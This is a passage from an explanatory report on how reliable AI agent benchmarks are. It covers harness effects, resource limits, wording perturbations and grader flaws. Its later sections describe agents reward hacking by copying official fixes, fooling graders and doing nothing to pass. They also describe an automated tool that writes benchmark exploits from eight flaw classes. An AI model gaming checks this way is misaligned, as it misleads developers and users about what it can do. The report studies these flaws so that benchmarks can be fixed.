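| GPT-3.5-Turbo | τ-bench, retail | 20.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | τ-bench, retail | 61.2% | 28.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | τ²-bench, retail | 81.1% | 45.6% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo gained on the database tasks largely because the original harness had often failed to parse its replies. On the retail tasks, it overtook the newer GPT-4o and finished 27 points ahead, though it is unlikely to be the better customer-service agent. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o's longer replies delayed its tool calls or broke the expected format. The shared harness also limited agents to 20 steps, and the original scores came from earlier reports, so the harness may not fully explain each difference.

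The shared harness also affected safety scores. On a benchmark of risky requests, Llama-3.1-70B's score fell from 31.2% to 21.0%. In the original harness, some dangerous actions had apparently failed only because the software could not parse them.

Changes on the web can also look like changes in an agent's ability. GPT-4o-mini scored 30.6% on a set of research tasks with live web access and 68.3% with saved pages. Some live pages had disappeared, and others blocked bots. The right information was also easier to find in the saved collection, because the researchers built it from the benchmark's own reference pages.

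### Swapping finished products

These large shifts involve mostly older models and harnesses built for research. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven recent models in three harnesses that programmers use: Anthropic's Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. They ran tasks from SWE-bench Verified without internet access, because in early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the real fix in 71% of their attempts.

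They also repeated runs with nothing changed, which most earlier comparisons had not done. On the 45 hardest tasks, repeating a run changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, and swapping the model changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, scores with the Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent harnesses differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models.

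OpenCode was the exception, scoring 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on the larger set with Qwen3.8-27B. The main suspected cause is a limit on the length of each reply. When a reply was cut off, Claude Code asked the model to continue, but OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended with a cut-off reply failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks, though the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

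Harnesses matter more when the model is weak or has a small context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited an agent's context window to 20,480 tokens. A harness that shortened old tool results and intervened when the agent got stuck raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, tested versions of the small model Qwen3-8B in four harnesses. Average success ranged from 2.1% in the worst harness to 9.3% in the best. Reinforcement learning on runs from all four harnesses raised success by less than one percentage point, and had no measurable effect in a fifth harness that the model had not trained in.

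Fine-tuning can make a model dependent on one harness, just as it can on tool names. In *CoTrace* (2026), a model solved 34.7% of SWE-bench Lite in mini-SWE-agent before fine-tuning and 24.7% after it. With a harness developed alongside the model, the fine-tuned version solved 35.0%. Much of the difference came from runs that ended without any change to the code, which fell from 155 to 64. Reporting only one of the two fine-tuned scores would have hidden either what the model could still do or how much it depended on the harness.

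### Do models do best with their maker's tools?

OpenAI trains its models to edit files by writing patches, which describe a change in a special format, while Anthropic trains its models to replace one piece of text with another. According to Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, either kind of model can use either tool, but the unfamiliar one leads to more mistakes and longer reasoning. They give no figures for the effect. Their company, Cursor, which makes a code editor, therefore gives each model the format it was trained with.

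In *Better Models*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) describes a more specific example from Pi, an independent harness. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields such as `requireUnique` when calling Pi's edit tool, which older Claude models had not done. The edits were correct in the calls Ronacher inspected, but Pi rejected them because of the extra fields. In one user's session, Opus 4.8 failed this way about 20% of the time. A strict mode that prevents the model from writing unlisted fields eliminated the problem.

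Ronacher thinks this happens because Anthropic now trains its models in Claude Code or something similar. Claude Code silently removes unknown fields, so a model that adds them would still finish its task and earn its reward, and training would do little to correct the mistake. Anthropic does not publish its training set-up, so this remains a guess, but an experiment by Liu and colleagues makes it more plausible. They trained Qwen3-4B on transactions and tested it on schema discovery. The model scored 49% when the training software rejected invalid calls, but less than 10% when the software executed them anyway.

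None of this seems to lower recent models' scores much. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On 391 other tasks, it scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. DeepSeek's own harness gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash no advantage either. Even removing the edit tools from Claude Code changed the result of an older model, Claude Opus 5, by at most one task. An agent with a command line can edit files without those tools, and agents can usually retry a failed call.

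Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, reached a similar result with a single harness for seven families of models. They adapted only a few details to each family, such as giving GPT models a patch tool and giving Grok 4.20 separate tools for viewing and editing because it did badly with a combined one. The harness matched or beat the developers' published scores in 61 of 66 cases. An outsider therefore seems able to reproduce most of what is in developers' own harnesses, as long as the tools suit the model.

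### More memory, higher score

The computing resources available during a test can also change the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. The strictest gave each task exactly the recommended memory and processing power, and stopped any task that exceeded them even for a moment. With no limit, the score was 6 points higher.

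Giving agents up to three times the recommended resources made fewer tasks crash, and errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%. The score barely changed, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so the extra resources were helping agents solve tasks they would otherwise have failed. In one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of software packages, which used up all the memory under strict limits. Other models wrote the necessary mathematics themselves and needed much less memory.

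Coding tasks on SWE-bench use less memory, and giving them five times as much raised the score by only 1.54 points. Gupta and colleagues found that removing both the memory and time limits on Terminal-Bench 2 raised scores by roughly 5 to 10%.

A model that scores higher because the test machine is powerful will lose that advantage on a customer's smaller machines, though it hasn't necessarily overfitted. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of any lead below 3 points unless the models were tested with the same set-up. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0, and any later change to them counts as a new major version that requires fresh runs.

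### Reporting the model and harness together

Someone who buys a coding agent gets both a model and a harness, so the most useful score for them is one that measures the combination. Lewis argues that coding benchmarks should treat the two as one unit, and Epoch AI already reports Terminal-Bench results this way. Zhu and colleagues agree that this is right for products and object only when people use such scores to compare models, because a rival's model in Claude Code has to work with a harness designed for Claude.

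GPT-4o's result in UniACE suggests that a single shared harness can favor some models over others. Testing each model in several harnesses, with repeated runs to average out noise, would show whether their ranking depends on the harness.

Even a fair score for a combination of model and harness may not carry over to other tasks. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), the best harness differed between collections of tasks for four of the five models. A company choosing a tool schema can get a fairly good answer from a small trial on its own tasks. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the ranking of schemas from about 100 real requests per schema had a correlation of 0.81 with the ranking from all 2,748. The correlation was only 0.57 when the ranking came from simple exercises generated from the tool descriptions.

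## How much do small changes in wording change what an agent does?

Rewording a request without changing its meaning usually lowers an agent's success rate by only a few percentage points. In experiments described above, rewritten issues lowered scores on SWE-bench Verified by at most 2 points, and typos and paraphrases lowered accuracy on single tool calls by less than 5. Leaving out a detail or misdescribing a tool can lower an agent's score by 20 points or more. Researchers often average all of these together as small changes, so the result depends heavily on which changes they included.

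Early research on wording changes tested single answers to single prompts. PromptRobust, a 2024 benchmark, altered letters, words and whole sentences in prompts. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentPerturb* that such studies showed small changes can substantially affect a model's answer. But an agent also has to act on its understanding of the prompt, often over dozens of steps.

### How an early mistake grows or disappears

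An agent's first action affects what it sees next. Suppose a customer's unusual phrasing leads an airline agent to open the wrong reservation. The agent may read the wrong dates, apply the refund rules to them and refuse the refund. Or it may notice that the passenger's name doesn't match and look again, in which case the phrasing doesn't affect the outcome.

An agent is more likely to fix a mistake that is easier to notice. If it has a probability r of noticing the mistake at each of k later steps, the mistake remains at the end with probability (1 − r)^k. Over ten steps, a mistake with r = 20% remains 11% of the time, and one with r = 2% remains 82% of the time.

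Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, tested how well older models recover from mistakes. They cut recorded runs off partway, added one faulty tool call and let the agent continue. The table shows how many percentage points of success this cost:

| Model | Wrong tool | Wrong argument value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.1 | 13.0 |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 4.6 | 20.3 |
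| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.4 | 13.0 |

The two models in the middle recovered much better from a wrong tool than from a wrong value. If an agent looking for flights calls a hotel tool, it gets back a list of hotels, which makes the mistake obvious. A flight search with the wrong date returns a normal list of flights, and Xiong and colleagues found that agents tended to trust such replies.

Newer models can also be slow to revise an early guess. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026), five models played a grid game with hidden rules that changed partway through. Some kept their early guess about the rules after the change.

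### Twelve altered versions of each task

AgentPerturb is a test of how agents cope with faulty inputs. Xu and colleagues altered four things that an agent reads:

- the user's message
- the procedures to follow, such as a plan or a company policy
- the context carried over from earlier conversations
- the tool schema, which they call the tool contract

The researchers altered each of four parts of a task in three ways, by removing something the agent needs, adding something irrelevant or introducing an error. This gave 12 altered versions of every task. In a programming task, for example, they could remove an error report from the earlier conversation, add an outdated review procedure next to the current one, or list a tool as `search-code` when its real name is `search_code`.

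One language model wrote the changes and another checked them. The checker had to confirm that only one of the four inputs had changed, that the goal and the correct answer had stayed the same, that the agent could still reach that answer, and that the task would run. If a change removed something essential, a simulated user would supply it when the agent asked. The checks may not catch every problem. One of the paper's own examples of an error changes the project branch the user wants to modify, which would change the goal.

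The researchers tested ten models in OpenAI's Codex CLI harness on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents has tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon has long tasks in everyday software and marks each one as a pass or a fail. Each model attempted every version of a task once. These are some of the scores:

| Model | APEX-Agents, original | APEX-Agents, altered | Toolathlon, original | Toolathlon, altered |
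|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 18.4 |

All ten models scored lower on the altered tasks of both benchmarks, but each original score comes from only 25 runs. On Toolathlon, a score of 25% has a standard error of almost 9 points, more than the average loss of 6.6. Chance could therefore explain any one model's loss there, though it is unlikely to have lowered all ten scores. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's loss of 41 points on APEX-Agents is far too large to be chance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost less than 4 points, although the two models differ by only one point on a general index of capability.

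The most harmful type of change also depended on the benchmark. Xu and colleagues could compare the 12 types for five of the models. On APEX-Agents, errors in the procedures did the most damage, but several other changes were almost as harmful. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's message was much worse than any other change. Leaving out a necessary detail changes more than the wording of a request, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of wording alone.

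### One deleted number

One of the APEX-Agents tasks shows how a small omission can lead to a wrong answer. The user asks how much value an acquisition would add to the company making it. Investors value the buyer at 17.1 times its yearly earnings (before interest, tax and certain other costs). It is buying a company with earnings of $466 million for 4.5 times that amount. If investors value the new earnings like the buyer's own, the gain in millions of dollars is

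(17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6

In the original version, the notes from an earlier conversation include the figure 17.1. The altered version leaves it out of the notes, but the figure still appears twice in a slide deck the agent can open, and the request mentions holding the buyer's multiples constant.

Following its notes, the agent searched the deck only for the earnings figure. It dismissed the remark about the buyer's multiples as irrelevant, calculated 4.5 × 466 = 2,097.0 and reported this as the answer. That is the price of the acquisition, not the value it adds. The agent could have recovered by reading more of the deck or asking the user for the missing multiple, but nothing it saw afterwards revealed its mistake.

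In another run, the notes gave the wrong names for some tools. Error messages made the problem obvious, and the agent guessed at the format of a call until one attempt worked at step 6. With the original notes, it had made the same call at step 2. The agent recovered from this problem, but it still gave a wrong final answer because of a different change to the notes.

Xu and colleagues read the logs of 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after passing the original. In 27, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. In two it briefly expressed doubt, and in the last it recognised a problem but gave up without asking the user. The most common first mistake, in 13 runs, was to accept a wrong value and use it in later steps. The researchers describe these 30 runs as all the cases of this kind, but only ten came from APEX-Agents, where the model's score fell by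 41 points over about 300 runs. Unless most of that drop was in partial credit, there should have been many more.

Mistakes in tool descriptions may be especially harmful when they trigger no error message. One altered description falsely claimed that a tool for reading text files worked only with certain file types. False descriptions lowered the success rate of the model Hunyuan-3-High by 21 points, compared with about 5 points for removing a tool or adding a fake one. This fits the idea that agents repair visible problems more easily. However, each type of change was tested on only about 20 cases, so the comparison is between a net loss of four tasks and a net loss of one.

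Altering a task can make an agent use more tokens even when it succeeds. Hunyuan-3-High's successful runs on altered tasks used 73% more tokens on average than its successful runs on the originals. The median hardly changed, so a few very long runs account for the increase.

### Difficult customers and unreliable tools

In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models with two kinds of noise. User noise includes vague or contradictory instructions, irrelevant details and changes of subject. Tool noise includes failed calls and missing or false results. Together they lowered scores by an average of 20.8% relative to the original scores.

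Tool noise lowered success more than user noise did. On τ²-bench, average success was 64% without noise, 56% with user noise and 42% with tool noise. Wang and colleagues explain that a model can often use general knowledge to work out what a badly worded request means, but it cannot guess what a broken tool would have returned. For most models, noise was most harmful in the middle of a task. The researchers suggest that agents are more cautious at the start and have fewer decisions left to get wrong near the end.

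These figures probably overstate the effect of ordinary noise. The researchers based the types of noise on logs of real conversations, but tuned their noise generator to reduce a strong agent's performance as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. On τ²-bench's retail tasks, vague requests lowered GPT-5.2's score from 73.2% to 55.2%, a larger drop than contradictory requests caused, although the researchers describe vague instructions as fairly harmless.

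Some noise appeared to help. On food delivery tasks, 13 of 17 models scored higher when the user added irrelevant information, and o3 rose from 39% to 56%. Wang and colleagues do not explain this. It is hard to see why irrelevant details would make an agent better at ordering food, so chance may affect these scores more than the reported spread of about 2 points suggests. On the airline tasks, each of the 16 models scored exactly the same with one type of user noise as without it, which also raises doubts about some of the detailed results.

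### Altered tool names in a single call

*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) applies changes of three strengths to tasks that need only one tool call, so an agent has little opportunity to amplify or repair a mistake. In one task, a user wants to get from a hotel to an exhibition centre by metro and asks for "the way to go, not just the time". The correct tool is `calculate_route`, and the most tempting wrong one is `estimate_travel_time`.

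The researchers altered tools in three ways, by changing their names, making their descriptions more abstract and making similar tools harder to tell apart. A light change to a name gives `get_weather` another readable name, while a heavy one may replace it with something like an internal code. They also altered users' requests, the results that tools return, and messages about errors or delays. These are the average success rates of the seven models:

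| What changed | No change | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names and descriptions | 99.4% | 99.5% | 91.9% | 84.1% |
| User's request | 98.8% | 95.8% | 86.6% | 49.4% |
| Results from the tool | 95.5% | 62.0% | 52.8% | 21.6% |
| Messages about errors and delays | 97.9% | 95.4% | 60.3% | 50.6% |

Readable new names had no measurable effect. Averaged over the three strengths of change, success was 93% with altered names, 93% with altered descriptions and about 90% with look-alike tools. Light changes to the request lowered success by 3 percentage points. Heavy changes halved it, but these can include a second goal or conditions that contradict each other.

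GPT-5.4-mini's loss from altered tools was also easy to repair. It solved 21 of 30 tasks when the tools had altered names and descriptions, and all 30 when the researchers also listed an alias next to each altered name. The model evidently could use the tools once it could identify them.

Real tasks can contain several problems at once. Zheng and colleagues tested five pairs of changes, such as look-alike tools combined with several competing results. At medium strength, success averaged about 89% with only the easier change, 62% with only the harder one, and 45% with both. If the two changes caused failures independently, success with both would be roughly 0.89 × 0.62 = 55%, so medium changes did more damage together than this simple estimate predicts. At heavy strength, the estimate was 21% and actual success was 20%.

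### The same prompt, run twice

An agent can fail an altered task for reasons unrelated to the change, because its behaviour varies between runs even when the prompt stays the same. In Liu and Han's comparison of harnesses, repeating a run changed the outcome of a median of 13% of the hardest coding tasks. If an agent solves a task with probability p, two runs of the same prompt will have different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 50% for a task it solves half the time and 18% for one it solves 90% of the time.

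This variation is especially misleading when researchers look only at tasks that the agent solved the first time. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. It will solve about 60 in the first run, and if it tries those 60 again with the same prompts, it will fail about 24. If researchers had reworded the prompts before the second run, they might have blamed the rewording for those failures. Rerunning all 100 tasks avoids this error, because the agent will also solve about 24 of the 40 tasks it failed before, and its score will stay near 60%.

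Xu and colleagues selected the 30 failures of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in this way after running each version only once, so some of those failures may be ordinary variation, even if the logs sometimes point to a specific cause, as in the acquisition task. Wang and colleagues ran each task four times and reported how much the results varied. On τ²-bench, user noise lowered o3's score from 70% to 68%, but each of those scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, so the drop is not clear evidence of an effect. Tool noise lowered the score to 57%.

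Current models also give inconsistent answers to much simpler questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, each with an original and three close variants. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), the variants change the wording, the objects or the layout.

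The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 86%, and GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%. This requirement is much stricter even if wording makes no difference. A model that answers each question correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get four in a row right 89% of the time.

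Kelly and colleagues deliberately left tools and harnesses out of the exam to test the models alone, so the results don't directly measure how agents behave. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so most of the mistakes have little to do with how a request is phrased. The researchers also made the exam harder by keeping only original questions that at least one of five models had failed in four attempts.

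### When does a drop point to overfitting?

An agent that does worse after a change in wording may have learned to rely on the benchmark's usual phrasing. But the new wording may also contain less information. *XYEval* (2026), a test of how agents respond to bad advice, separates the bug descriptions in SWE-bench Verified from the suggestions that users add to them. A user might write, for example, that a variable is probably empty at line 45 of a particular file. Shortening that issue to a one-line request would remove a useful clue, and a human programmer would probably take longer to find the bug too.

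Researchers who intend to keep a task solvable may still remove too much information. Zheng and colleagues asked a person to recover the answer from tool results with missing information. The person could recover at least part of it in all 20 cases with light changes but in only 7 of 20 with heavy changes, so an agent's failure on the other 13 is not evidence of a weakness.

Agents can also be sensitive to wording without having overfitted to a benchmark. Zheng and colleagues wrote their own tools, so the models are unlikely to have practised with them, but heavy changes to names and descriptions still lowered success by 15 points. Kelly and colleagues likewise wrote new questions for their exam. Models may be applying general habits from training, or some names may simply be unclear. Either can cause problems in real use, but neither means that an earlier benchmark score was inflated.

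To show fitting, researchers would have to make the same kind of change to a familiar benchmark and to new tasks of the same type and difficulty. If F and N are the original scores on the familiar and new tasks, and F′ and N′ are the scores after the change, the quantity of interest is

excess drop = (F − F′) − (N − N′)

Suppose rewording lowers an agent's score from 70% to 50% on the familiar benchmark and from 68% to 60% on new tasks. The excess drop is 20 − 8 = 12 points, which suggests that the agent relied on the familiar wording. The other 8 points reflect its general sensitivity to wording and any information lost in the rewording. If both scores had fallen by 20 points, there would be no sign of fitting to the benchmark.

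This comparison needs many tasks, because it combines the errors of four scores. With 500 tasks in each set, one run per version and independent errors, the standard error of the excess drop would be a little over 4 points. With 25 tasks in each set, as in AgentPerturb's two benchmarks, it would be about 19 points. Running the original and reworded versions of every task several times would reduce the error. A control model that has not seen the familiar benchmark would also help, since it should lose about as much on both sets if the changes are equally hard.

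AgentPerturb, AgentNoiseBench and ToolRobustBench do not include this comparison. Chen and colleagues came closest. When they disguised software projects, GPT-5.4-mini's score fell on SWE-bench Verified but not on newer tasks, though it had solved few of those to begin with. Most of the drop also came from renaming code rather than rewording issues. A small drop after rewording doesn't rule out overfitting, since a model that has memorised how programmers fixed a bug may match any clear description of the bug to that fix.

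## How can an agent pass an automatic check without doing the task?

An agent can pass an automatic check without doing the task if an easier action produces the result the check requires. It might copy a published answer, interfere with the grading program, or do nothing. This is possible because an automatic grader checks only part of an agent's work, so the rest can be wrong or missing.

### What three common graders leave unchecked

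| Grader | What it inspects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answer match | The text of the final answer | A guess, or a reply that lists many possible answers |
| Unit tests | The results of running the agent's code on chosen inputs | Code that fails on other inputs |
| Comparison of final states | The database, files or website after the agent finishes | An agent that did nothing, if nothing needed to change |

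Answer matching can be too strict or too loose. A program that compares whole answers may reject "fourteen" when the answer key has "14", while one that searches for "14" anywhere in the reply may accept "not 14" or a list of every number up to 20. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that the checks for 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 3.6% of its retail tasks look for a piece of text from the database. An agent that printed the whole database would pass them.

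Some unit tests in SWE-bench reject correct fixes, as described above, but unit tests can also accept bad ones. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which agents had to add a cache, which saves results so that a program can reuse them. The tests checked only how the code handled failures, so a cache that never saved anything would pass. KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics chips, varied the numbers in its test data but never the data's shape or layout in memory. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated the share of programs judged correct by 31 percentage points.

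Comparing final states doesn't cover what the agent told the customer along the way. A grader may also check for the wrong sign of success. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can break into vulnerable websites. One of its checks searched a database log for a certain command without confirming that the database had executed it. According to Zhu and colleagues, this flaw inflated performance by 32.5%.

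### A correct answer in the wrong format

Suppose a benchmark asks how many seats are left on a flight, and the correct answer is 14. The grader reads only the text after the marker "Answer:", but the instructions don't mention this. Agent C replies "There are 14 seats left" and fails. Agent D, whose developers trained it on runs that had passed this grader, replies "Answer: 14" and passes.

Over 100 such questions, C finds the correct answer 80 times but happens to use the marker in only 60% of its replies. D finds the correct answer 60 times and always uses the marker. If C's use of the marker has nothing to do with whether it is right, their expected scores are

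- for C, 80% × 60% = 48%
- for D, 60% × 100% = 60%

D, the worse agent, scores 12 points higher than C. If the benchmark's designers changed the marker to "Result:" and explained this clearly, C could score up to 80%. D would score zero if it kept writing "Answer:", just as some fine-tuned agents kept calling `click` after the shop had renamed it.

Zhu and colleagues found this kind of hidden assumption in the grader for MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and they cite an analysis in which such assumptions lowered measured performance by 5.3%. They count a wrong format as a real failure if the instructions specify the format, since following instructions is part of the task.

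Dan and colleagues found a similar problem in SWE-Bench Pro. Agents had to make a security scanner list the applications on a Mac. The instructions said to use the name of an application's folder if the application's own name was unreadable, so some agents reported `Sample.app`. The test accepted only `Sample`. No agent passed until engineers added an instruction to remove `.app`, and then all five systems they tested passed.

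The tests for 141 of the benchmark's 731 tasks were flawed, mainly because requirements were missing from the instructions. The engineers repaired 119 of the tasks and discarded the other 22.

### The agent that does nothing

Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is used to check whether an agent can succeed at a task only if it has the ability being tested, and whether a pass means that the agent succeeded. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, seven had problems with the first criterion and seven with the second.

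A well-known example is τ-bench, where some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking, sees that the ticket is non-refundable and refuses, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that sends only empty replies also leaves it unchanged, so it passes too. Such an agent passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks.

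An agent can pass 19 of the 50 airline tasks without changing anything, which makes scores hard to interpret. An agent that scores 60% has passed 30 tasks, but if those include all 19, it has solved only 11 of the 31 tasks that required it to change something.

Sierra has repaired many individual tasks since then, but apparently not this flaw. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) counts 29 airline tasks that changed in τ³-bench, the corrected version from March 2026. The changes it describes are to customers' instructions and the expected actions. *Veritas* (November 2026) reports running a do-nothing agent on airline and banking tasks. On 24 tasks, all from the airline set, the correct solution changes nothing in the database, and the grader could not tell it from doing nothing. *Veritas* calls the benchmark τ²-bench, but it probably tested the corrected version, because the banking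 tasks were introduced in τ³-bench, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*.

The checklist also revealed errors that lower scores. In OSWorld, where agents operate a desktop computer, 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks had broken because real websites had changed. This lowered one agent's score on those 46 tasks by 28 points.

### BenchJack's audit of ten benchmarks

Checking a benchmark by hand is slow, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) automated the work in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* Their system, BenchJack, has a coding agent study how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, search for flaws, then write and test an exploit. The exploit must use the benchmark's official starting point and rely only on information and actions available to an agent during the test.

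The search uses eight classes of flaw, which the researchers derived from past incidents:

| Class | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the grader share an environment |
| Answers within reach | The agent can find the solution in a file or online |
| Running untrusted code | The grader executes material that the agent controls |
| Open to persuasion | Text written by the agent can sway a judge model |
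| Weak text matching | A few expected words are enough to pass |
| Gaps in the scoring rules | The grader checks something easier than the task |
| Unverified results | The grader accepts reports that the agent could have altered |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has more access than the task requires |

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and produced a working exploit for each benchmark. The exploits earned near-perfect scores on nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and WebArena, without solving a single task. The score on AgentBench was below 90%. Most flaws affected either one task or a whole benchmark, so the total is a poorer measure of the danger than the few flaws that exposed every task in a benchmark. The most common benchmark-wide flaws were poor isolation and unverified results.

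The researchers then had another coding agent repair the benchmarks. One round of repairs stopped nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones. The share of hackable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After up to three rounds of attack and repair, that share was below 10% on all four and zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

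Wang and colleagues picked these four benchmarks because they had responded well to the first repairs, so others would probably do worse. For instance, the researchers think a benchmark needs a new design if the agent and the grader run in the same process. A result of zero means only that BenchJack found no more exploits. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an earlier audit by the same team, in which the exploits scored 73% on OSWorld. The later audit reached a near-perfect score there.

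### Copied fixes in ordinary runs

Wang and colleagues told BenchJack to find exploits, so its results show how far agents could inflate their scores, but not how often they do so without being told to.

IQuest-Coder-V1 is an open coding model whose developers reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. According to Wang and colleagues, the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by searching the project's history and copying the official fix. It could do this because the developers had used an outdated test environment that still contained later changes to the code. AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1* reports that they corrected the score to 76.2% after a rerun in the official environment. CAISI would call this solution contamination, but many researchers also count copying the fix as reward hacking.

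Newer models have retrieved existing fixes more often than older ones. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) describes an audit by the company Cursor of 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of its successful runs, the agent had retrieved the fix, usually from the public web. When Cursor removed the project history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

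Dan and colleagues report that a frontier model, which they do not name, copied the official solution on 351 tasks it had solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. These cases make it possible to compare how much agents copied with how much they gained:

| Model and benchmark | Points from passes with copied fixes | Points lost without access | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQuest-Coder-V1, SWE-bench Verified | about 20 | 5.2 | 26% |
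| Claude Opus 4.8, SWE-bench Pro | 55 | 14.1 | 26% |
| Unnamed model, SWE-Bench Pro | 48 | 15.6 | 32% |

In all three cases, the agents kept about two thirds or more of these points when they could no longer copy. A high rate of copying therefore doesn't mean most of the score is false. The estimates are rough, because chance affects reruns and blocking the web also removes legitimate help such as documentation. Some agents may also have remembered the fixes they could no longer look up.

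Developers can prevent much of this copying. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) found that all four agent benchmarks it used leaked answers through project history or web search. After the developers removed the history and checked their models' runs with a judge model and by hand, they found no significant reward hacking.

### How often do agents cheat?

In 2025 the research organisation METR found reward hacking in 30.4% of o3's runs on RE-Bench, a set of tasks where agents could see how the scoring worked, and in 0.7% of its runs on another set, HCAST. More recent measurements also differ greatly between benchmarks and models.

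In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 programming projects that would take a person 40 to 400 hours, such as building a spreadsheet program. They checked all 1,300 runs for signs of cheating with the help of a judge model. In 13.8% of runs, the agent took at least one step towards an exploit, and in 10.2% it submitted work containing a clear attempt to bypass the grader. GPT-5.5 did so in 26.0% of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%.

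None of the 132 submitted exploits earned credit. The researchers had tried to break each task themselves before using it and added several layers of checks. However, they could count only exploits that left traces. An exploit that fooled both the grader and the audit would have looked like a legitimate pass, so the true rates may be higher.

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. They recorded a violation only if they had evidence that the agent knowingly used an exploit and that the exploit affected, or was meant to affect, its grade. Some undeserved passes did not meet this standard. For example, one agent passed after claiming that a work was number 17 on a list of artworks, though the web page it had opened showed only the list's introduction.

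The rates on SWE-Bench Pro changed dramatically from one model to the next. The table gives the share of passed tasks on which at least one run contained a violation:

| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

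The latest models appear to cheat much less, but this may be because they had fewer opportunities. Luo and colleagues used existing records, and access to project history and the internet varied between runs. The count also includes only passed tasks, and an agent that stops copying may fail the task. Excluding failed tasks explains only a little of the difference between the two Fable models, since Fable 5 had violations on 67% of the 36 tasks that both models passed.

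The violation rate also varies by benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol had violations on 13% of tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 68% in SWE-Bench Pro, where most of the violations involved finding the official fix in the project's history.

### A learned habit or fresh problem-solving?

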